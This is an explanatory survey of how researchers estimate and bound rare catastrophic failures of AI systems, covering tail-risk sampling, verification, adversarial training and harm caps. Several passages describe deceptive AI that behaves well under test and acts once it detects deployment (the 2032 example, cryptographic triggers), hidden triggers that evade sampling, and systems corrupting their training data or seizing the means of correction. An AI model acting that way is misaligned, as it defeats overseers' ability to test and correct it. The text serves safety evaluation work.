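In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests. They first collected one reply to each request, generated by always taking the most probable next word, and then 10,000 random replies. A separate model judged whether each reply was harmful.

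| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 attempts.

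Repeated sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. The judge here seems to be more accurate than that, since for 82% of the requests it flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's replies. But measuring smaller probabilities requires a more accurate judge.

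To use fewer samples, Angell and colleagues drew replies from a copy of each model altered to produce harmful replies more often, and weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the copy. This is importance sampling with replies in place of inputs. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. With 500 ordinary replies, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing an event that rare. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made things up in reply to harmless but leading questions. The method reduced the number of samples most for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

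These comparisons check the method only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000, because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary replies and they left out requests that produced no harmful replies. Some of the reported estimates are far smaller. For one request about how to demean someone for their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm.

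Whether that figure is right may matter little in practice, since rewording a request can raise the estimate sharply even when the new wording isn't meant as an attack. Another wording of the same request raised the estimate to 0.0015. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewording that request raised the estimate from exactly zero to 0.14. For Phi-4, rewording a request about spreading xenophobia raised it from about one in a million to 0.19. If users were equally likely to use each of the 25 rewrites of the xenophobia request, Phi-4 would reply harmfully at least 0.76% of the time, about 8,000 times as often as to the original wording.

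The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason before they answer.

### Lower bounds that are certain

The estimates described so far can be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Nazeri and colleagues, instead gives a provable lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply to a single prompt.

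A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The possible replies therefore form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities along it. The method searches this tree for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Because it counts no branch twice and never counts a harmless one, the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses many harmful branches. This lower bound is certain, so it needs no confidence level. More computing can raise the total but never lower it.

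For one prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, a search that generated 1,000 tokens found harmful branches with a total probability of about 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful replies, so its estimate and lower limit were both zero. Its upper limit was 5.2%, which corresponds to about 70 sampled replies. For a prompt to Phi-4, the search gave a lower bound of about 2 in 100 trillion, and sampling gave an upper limit of 26%.

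The lower bound can show that a system is unsafe. If a developer had promised a harm probability below one in a billion for the first prompt, the lower bound of 4 in 10 million would refute that promise. If the prompt made up 1% of deployment inputs and each harmful reply cost 1,000,000, the expected cost would be at least 0.004, whatever the other inputs were.

A safety claim needs an upper bound, and the only one here is the 5.2% from sampling. A low lower bound does not show that the system is safe, because the search may have missed harmful replies. In principle, the tree could also give an upper bound, equal to one minus the total probability of all replies the search has found to be harmless. But to certify a bound of one in a million, the search would have to cover all but a millionth of the probability, and replies of up to 128 tokens have far too many branches for that.

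The guarantee also depends on how well harm is defined. In three of the experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, and some flagged replies began by warning the user that the activity was illegal.

### Forecasts for larger numbers of queries

An evaluator who knows the probability of harm for each of a thousand queries may want to estimate the highest probability among a hundred thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

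They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the behaviour in question. They then convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

which rises with the probability. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is close to a straight line in ψ once ψ is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

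Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 1,000,000, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the number of zeros in the odds by two thirds, from six to four. The straight line implies that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly have produced no failures.

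In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was less accurate and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

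The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low a third of the time, sometimes by a factor of thousands, are useful for deciding where to look next but cannot serve as upper bounds.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because a model can compute that in a single pass. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful reply. If a fraction F of test queries have a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is 1 − F^n. With F = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 63%. They tested this method on 7,725 rewrites of harmful requests, using 30% of them to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were close. They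 seem to have split the rewrites at random. If so, nearly every request had rewrites in both groups, and the queries they predicted were new wordings of requests already in the 30%.

Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so their method extrapolates to more queries, not to different kinds of queries. They suggest that data from a limited release could reduce the mismatch, but not changes over time. The straight-line extrapolation is reliable only if the ten highest test scores have the same causes as the higher scores that occur in deployment. If one query in 50,000 contains a hidden trigger that always produces harm, a test of 1,000 queries will probably not include the trigger, and in that case the extrapolation will miss the risk.

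### Estimates without a failing input

All these methods have to produce a failure, or at least compute the probability of a particular one. The Alignment Research Center is looking for methods that need to do neither, because a failure can be too rare to find but still likely enough to be unacceptable.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. An evaluator can estimate it by measuring each condition separately, which takes about three million samples instead of the 10¹⁸ needed for direct sampling.

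Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the conditions are independent. If one cause produced all three together, each would still have a probability of one in a million, but so would the catastrophe, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. Measuring each condition separately would not reveal this error, so the evaluator has to learn from the system's internals whether the conditions share a cause.

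One way to use a network's internals is to approximate the distribution of its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) one layer at a time. The Alignment Research Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed as it stands, and illustrates one of the flaws with a small network. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that doesn't track how the first answer depends on the input treats the answers as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

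Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a chosen token would be a language model's top prediction. They used models with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently, using eight distributions that produced, for example, random English words or fragments of computer code. For each distribution, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running more than four billion inputs. The methods could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

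Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that used the model's gradients to find inputs favouring the chosen token. One adjusted each position in the text separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it make use of combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger models.

The other two methods extrapolate from activations. The better one splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This makes about four billion artificial activations from 65,000 real ones, and the estimate is the share of them that yield the chosen token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score.

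Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of extrapolation, and the bell curve did barely better than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton still prefer extrapolation as a research direction because searching for an input is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

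This ranking depended partly on how the estimates were scored. Many estimates were zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator would not have the true probabilities in practice. They used the same models and inputs with a scoring rule that accepts zeros, and found that without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which is the worst possible error for a safety estimate.

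They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the chosen token and makes new variations of them. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the better extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the older extrapolation method won because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator of catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias, but it doesn't guarantee that any given estimate is high enough. The new method also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and it produced some large underestimates where the fit was poor.

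The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random, untrained weights. Its method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs, tracking the mean, the spread and other numbers that describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. This doesn't require running the network on any inputs. With about as much computing as running 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. An estimate from 5,695 random samples is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695.

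This is progress on a problem where sampling had seemed hard to beat, but the networks were untrained. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, and that training can make some complicated ones important. The researchers suspect that an estimator for a trained network will need extra information, gathered during training, about which departures to track. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) still describes an estimator of this kind for catastrophes as a goal. Nobody can yet use these methods to estimate the risk from a large trained model.

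### Choosing the distribution to sample

Even a good estimate is an average over the distribution the evaluator chose. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that distribution shift might make its estimates highly uninformative about how often a system will act catastrophically in practice. It proposes estimating the failure rate on a wider distribution than the training data, created by adding noise to that data or by having other AI systems alter or invent inputs.

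Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could write news articles dated that year, but a wrong detail, such as an unlikely president, might let the model detect the test. So the testers fill in the details at random and hope that some combination is convincing. If they can estimate the probability of catastrophe across all the combinations, they don't need to find the convincing one.

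Suppose an article convinces the model only if three details look right, and random choice gets each one right one time in a hundred. Then one article in a million convinces the model, so the estimated probability of catastrophe is one in a million. In the real 2032, every article is convincing and the model fails every time. The density ratio on these inputs is a million, so κ · p equals 1. An evaluator who accepted the system because the estimate was low would have made a serious mistake.

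The Alignment Research Center argues that an evaluator does not need to estimate the rate of catastrophic actions precisely. Such actions are complicated, so a well-meaning system should almost never take one by accident, while a deceptive system would sometimes take one deliberately. The evaluator only has to tell these two cases apart. This requires a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a harmless system never meets it by chance, and a detector that recognises a catastrophe when it happens.

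The chosen distribution must also be able to produce the dangerous input. A deceptive system might wait for an event that it expects but the testers do not, such as the solution of a particular cryptographic puzzle. If the testers cannot generate that input, no estimate over their distribution will reveal the danger. The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to build estimates that include what the system knows about its future inputs, but it has no method for this yet.

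### Where the estimates enter a robust bound

A better estimate of p improves the parts of a bound that come from P. It gives the expected test cost and, when the cost is either 0 or 1,000,000, the variance. The next table shows the worst-case expected cost at a radius or contamination level of 0.01 when the evaluator can establish a much lower failure rate than in the running example.

| Failure rate under P | Expected test cost | Chi-squared | KL | Contamination |
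|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 101 | about 1,572 | about 10,001 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | about 309 | 10,000 |

The chi-squared bound falls by a factor of a million, the KL bound by a factor of five, and the contamination bound by about 0.01%. Using the second row as a certificate requires an upper limit on the failure rate. Tests without failures give such a limit, but a limit of 10⁻¹⁸ would take 3 × 10¹⁸ of them. Importance sampling, forecasts and extrapolation from activations can produce estimates this small, but those estimates may be too low.

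The same methods can measure rare failures under each kind of contamination the developers have listed, such as snow, fog and tunnels for the driverless car. They do not reduce the tail term for kinds of contamination that are not on the list.

A more accurate estimator would not remove that term, because even a perfect one would return the same failure rate under P for systems A and B. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to choose a distribution that includes z, the input on which only B fails.

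A distribution that gives every allowed prompt the same probability would include any catastrophic prompt. But if prompts are 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. The estimator would have to distinguish a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, for a system with one catastrophic prompt, from a rate of zero, for a system with none. This is as hard as determining whether a catastrophic prompt exists.

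## Limiting the worst case itself

Evaluators can rarely show that ε is negligible, so keeping the tail term ε · sup c small usually requires lowering sup c. Developers can try to rule out the most harmful behaviour on every allowed input, or limit the harm that any behaviour could do.

### Searching for failures and training against them

An adversarial search looks for the inputs on which a system does worst. The highest cost it finds is a lower bound on the supremum, so if a red team finds an input with a cost of 40,000, the supremum is at least 40,000. A search that finds no failures gives no upper bound, because the costs of untried inputs are still unknown.

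The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano illustrates this by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching would find the first 24. Users who together search a thousand times as long would find about ten more, and these need not be milder than the first 24.

In adversarial training, developers search for failures, add them to the training data, and search again after training. Fixing 99 of 100 equally severe failures does not reduce the worst case. Rohin Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, thinks an adversary with enough extra information might plausibly find every failure, but that it would be very hard to know whether it had found them all.

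Christiano also proposed an early test of the method, which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they chose the simple task of continuing a story by one sentence without injuring any character. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected those it classified as injurious. An injurious sentence that the classifier accepted counted as a catastrophe.

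They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote 1,492 of the new training examples by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased examples of this kind to make another 12,514. Contractors wrote the last 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score. After the three rounds, the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

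An ordinary test could not detect this improvement. Of 100,033 random story continuations, 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier missed two of these, and the classifiers from later rounds missed two or three. The miss rates were low largely because the threshold was strict. It rejected any continuation scoring above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Human raters still liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones, probably because a story can continue in many harmless ways.

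A failure's full cost counts towards the worst case even if the failure takes 26 minutes to find. If costs depend on severity, training could lower the worst-case cost by leaving only milder failures, and the contractors' results suggested that it had. In a sample of ten examples they found against the final classifier, the most blatant only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they produced examples with direct injuries, so the apparent drop in severity was at least partly due to who was searching.

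More capable systems have had the same weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that even superhuman game-playing systems are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack, and warns that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance. Angell and colleagues' experiments with reworded requests suggest that language models still had this weakness in 2026.

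In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe SoundnessBench, a set of problems whose designers planted failures that standard search methods have trouble finding. A tool that reports a network with a planted failure as safe is therefore wrong, even if a long search has found no failure.

### Proof over a region of inputs

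Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, whereas a test checks one input at a time (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If a proof shows that the cost is at most 10 on every allowed input, then at ε = 0.01 the tail term is at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, whatever R is, and the evaluator does not have to sample R.

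A common technique starts from the ranges of the inputs and works out the range of each number in the network, layer by layer. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds y₁ and y₂, treating their ranges separately gives a total between −4 and 4. But the total equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A tighter method called CROWN finds this range because it writes its bounds in terms of the original inputs. Both ranges are valid, but only the tighter one proves that the total never reaches 3.

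Many networks also apply the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a number could be either positive or negative, CROWN encloses the function between two straight lines, which loosens the bounds. When the bounds are too loose to prove the property, an incomplete verifier returns "unknown". A complete verifier splits the region in two, with the number negative in one part and positive in the other, and repeats the check on each. With enough time, it always finds either a proof or a failing input. But splitting on each uncertain number can double the number of parts, so 50 such numbers could produce about 10¹⁵ parts.

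The next table lists some problems from the 2026 competition to show the scale at which the field works. It does not show which problems the tools solved.

| System | Size | Inputs covered | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons, five inputs | Stated ranges of the aircraft's state | The advice follows given rules |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | Two to six state variables | Every state in a bounded space | The controlled system stays safe |
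| Small vision transformers | Two or three layers | Every image within 1/255 per pixel of a test image | The classification stays correct |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | Changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | The classification stays correct |

Proofs exist for networks of more than 100 million parameters. *Veriphi* (2026) applied a verifier to a model with 105.8 million parameters that schedules cargo for Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft. On four of ten sampled problems, the verifier proved that the model's behaviour was robust to changes of up to 5% in figures such as demand and delays. Each problem took 2.6 seconds on average.

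Such a proof covers only inputs near one problem or one image, and an unfamiliar input far away could still have a cost of 1,000,000. The proofs for the control tasks come much closer to what the tail term requires, because each covers every state in the space. But these tasks have at most six state variables, and the proofs assume that the equations describing the controlled system are right.

A proof may not hold for the program that actually runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks round their results, so an input very close to a boundary can satisfy the property in the proof but violate it when the network runs. Verifiers can also contain bugs, and the competition deducts 150 points from a tool for each wrong answer and awards 10 for each right one.

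For language models, the number of inputs is a more basic obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that if the inputs are all texts up to some length, a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to query every one, which is infeasible even for short texts. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of texts with a compact description, such as a grammar. It also argues against enforcing a Lipschitz constant instead, because some tasks require a model to focus sharply on particular tokens, which the constraint would prevent.

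The competition's language problems concern only small classifiers with 128 hidden units. These classifiers take in a sentence as a list of 30 numbers, produced by a separate language model that is not verified. A proof covers a box around the numbers for some known rewordings of a sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside that box.

### Why computing the supremum is hard

Verifying a network can be as hard as solving the logic puzzle 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true", and solving it means deciding whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies them all. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method solves every case.

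A network with one hidden layer can represent any puzzle of this kind. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The number

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₃) − x₄)

is 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of these numbers over all clauses, so that it equals 1 when every clause is true. The inputs could also be fractions, so a second output detects them by adding up

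x − 2 · ReLU(x − ½)

over all variables. For inputs between 0 and 1, this sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

Suppose a system fails, at a cost of 1,000,000, exactly when the first output is 1 and the second is 0. The supremum of its cost is 1,000,000 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it does not. A method that could find the supremum for every network could therefore determine whether any given 3-SAT puzzle has a solution. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 such networks, half of them for puzzles with solutions, which tests verifiers on problems whose answers the organisers already know.

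This argument concerns the hardest networks, and a developer's own network may be easier. Christiano suggests that verification could still work if developers train a system to be easy to verify and prove only a simple property that it satisfies with room to spare. Ladner and colleagues tested image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, one classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier proved that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For another, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six classifiers and 60,000 problems, the verifier left 5% of the problems undecided after 1,000 seconds on each. Training for verification helps, but the classifiers that withstand larger changes are much less accurate.

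### Defining a catastrophe

A verifier also needs a precise statement of the property it has to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that anyone who could define correct behaviour mathematically would probably not need a neural network. Image verification avoids this problem by taking a test image with a known label and requiring the network to give that label to all images close to it. Inputs far from the test images have no known label, and "large-scale harm" is much harder to define than a misclassified image.

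Shah thinks this problem alone looks like a deal-breaker for verification. One of Christiano's suggestions is to use a slow but trustworthy model of a human overseer as the definition of catastrophe. A verifier would then prove that a faster system never does anything the overseer would call catastrophic. Shah replies that this might work in theory but would take a lot of computation, because most verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the definition. The overseer's judgements would also have to extend to every possible input. Christiano answers that a somewhat slower definition should only make verification somewhat slower.

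The Alignment Research Center describes how developers might build a catastrophe detector from a weaker AI system they trust. The weaker system would question the stronger system about its plans, run its own experiments, take more time to think, and flag anything it did not understand. It might still miss a catastrophe the stronger system had disguised, or raise so many false alarms that nobody could tell a harmless system from a deceptive one. The center does not yet know how to build a detector that avoids both problems.

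### Malign and benign failures

Christiano distinguishes benign failures, in which the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly, from malign failures, in which it continues to act competently but pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thinks developers neither can nor need to eliminate every benign failure, but he hopes they can rule out malign ones by inspecting the system's internals.

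He argues that training makes a model good at what it does on the training inputs, so any part that does nothing on those inputs has had no chance to become intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must rely on parts that are also active in training, even though they cause no harm there. An inspector could therefore look for these parts while the model handles ordinary inputs, without first finding the input that triggers the failure.

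To illustrate this, Christiano imagines aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. In every test, the humans solve the problems they are given. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

If the argument is right, inspection could help an evaluator tell system A from system B, which fails only on an input z that P never produces. If B fails on z because it has been waiting for an opportunity, the reasoning that makes it wait may be visible on test inputs. But if B misreads z, its activity on test inputs may be identical to A's.

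Shah doubts that inspection can provide a guarantee, because nobody can show that inspection tools reveal every failure in a form people can understand. He also took the argument to assume that AI systems generalise poorly beyond their training data, which he found plausible but was not confident about. Christiano replied that he was claiming only that the intelligent parts must do something during training, whatever they do elsewhere. Shah accepted this, but it does not address his doubt about the tools.

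Using the same tools to correct a system is also risky, because developers who repeatedly train away the failures they can detect may be left with those they can't. Christiano would use inspection this way only if he had great confidence in the tools. Otherwise, he would treat a catastrophic failure found inside a model as a near miss that calls for seriously reworking the project. The Alignment Research Center does plan to train models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low, so its plan calls for an estimator that is robust to adversarial pressure.

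Without a guarantee, inspection changes the probability of a hidden failure but not the worst case. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 1% chance that a system is like B, and that the inspection would expose 90% of such systems with no false alarms. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. At ε = 0.01, the expected cost from this failure, averaged over the evaluator's uncertainty, falls from at most 100 to about 10. A bound that holds even if the system is like B must still include a tail term of 10,000.

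Excluding all malign failures would lower the worst-case cost only if the worst benign failure cost less. For a payment agent, it might not, because an agent that misreads an account number can lose as much money as one that steals.

### Low stakes and retraining

Developers can limit how much harm bad behaviour does instead of ruling it out. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, they care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

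In his formal definition, ρ is the most that one choice can matter, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The number k is the delay before developers can retrain the system on a decision, counted in decisions. Over T decisions, the system should lose at most roughly

ρ · k · √T

compared with a well-behaved system, up to a constant factor. Per decision, this is ρ · k/√T, which shrinks as T grows. If ρ is 1,000 and k is 100, the loss per decision after 100 million decisions is about 10, leaving out the constant. If ρ is 1,000,000, it is about 10,000, and bringing it down to 10 would take a million times as many decisions.

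Under this assumption, developers do not have to know R in advance. When a new kind of input appears, the system may handle it badly until the developers collect examples and retrain it, which stops the losses. If the system makes 10,000 bad decisions before retraining and each costs at most 1,000, the shift costs at most 10 million, whatever the new inputs are and whatever share of traffic they make up.

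The argument depends on someone recognising the bad decisions, because retraining on wrong feedback would not correct them. The √T guarantee has also been proved only for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Neural networks do not have convex losses, although Christiano expects them to behave similarly in practice.

The argument fails when harm is irreversible, because retraining after a failure can only prevent further ones. If a single decision can destroy something irreplaceable, ρ is already too large, however well the system behaves later. A system might also corrupt its own training data or take control of the resources needed to correct it, and the delay k would then have no limit. Christiano treats low stakes as a simpler problem to solve first and does not expect the assumption to hold in practice. He also says that even low-stakes decisions can add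 up to a disaster if people cannot understand what the system is doing.

### The running example with a lower maximum cost

Suppose that the system in the running example is the first payment agent, and its developers move it to an account that never holds more than 1,000. The agent itself does not change and still fails on one test input in a million. Its expected test cost falls from 1 to 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001. At ε = 0.01, the tail term falls from 10,000 to 10, and the bound is

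0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.00099

compared with 10,000.99 before.

| Contamination level ε | Bound with a maximum cost of 1,000,000 | Bound with a maximum cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 2 | about 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 101 | about 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | about 10,001 | about 10 |
| 1 in 10 | about 100,001 | about 100 |

The cap also makes ε easier to check. For a tolerated cost of 2, it raises the break-even level of ε from about one in a million to about one in 500. With a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, an operator could then use about 1,500 deployment inputs, instead of three million, to confirm that ε was below the break-even level.

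However, the cap applies to each decision, and an agent can make many. Suppose a job requires moving 1,000,000 in total, and the owner refills the account after every payment. The agent makes 1,000 payments, each with a bound of 10.00099, so the bound for the whole job is 10,000.99, the same as before. The cap saves money on this job only if someone checks the payments and can stop the agent. If the owner checks each payment before refilling the account and stops the agent at the first error, the job can lose at most 1,000. If the owner checks only after every tenth payment, it can lose 10,000.

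A real limit of this kind restricts the harm itself, whereas capping the recorded costs leaves the harm unchanged. The bank, not the agent, has to enforce the limit, and the limit must cover every kind of harm that counts towards the cost. An agent with 1,000 in its account might still leak customer records, and the supremum then includes the cost of the leak.

The Alignment Research Center notes that blocking a system's output in a high-stakes situation could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe action to fall back on. A bank can usually delay a suspicious payment for a day, but a driverless car on a motorway cannot wait for a human to approve its next turn. Developers who add a limit therefore have to include the harm from blocking an action when they compute the new worst case.
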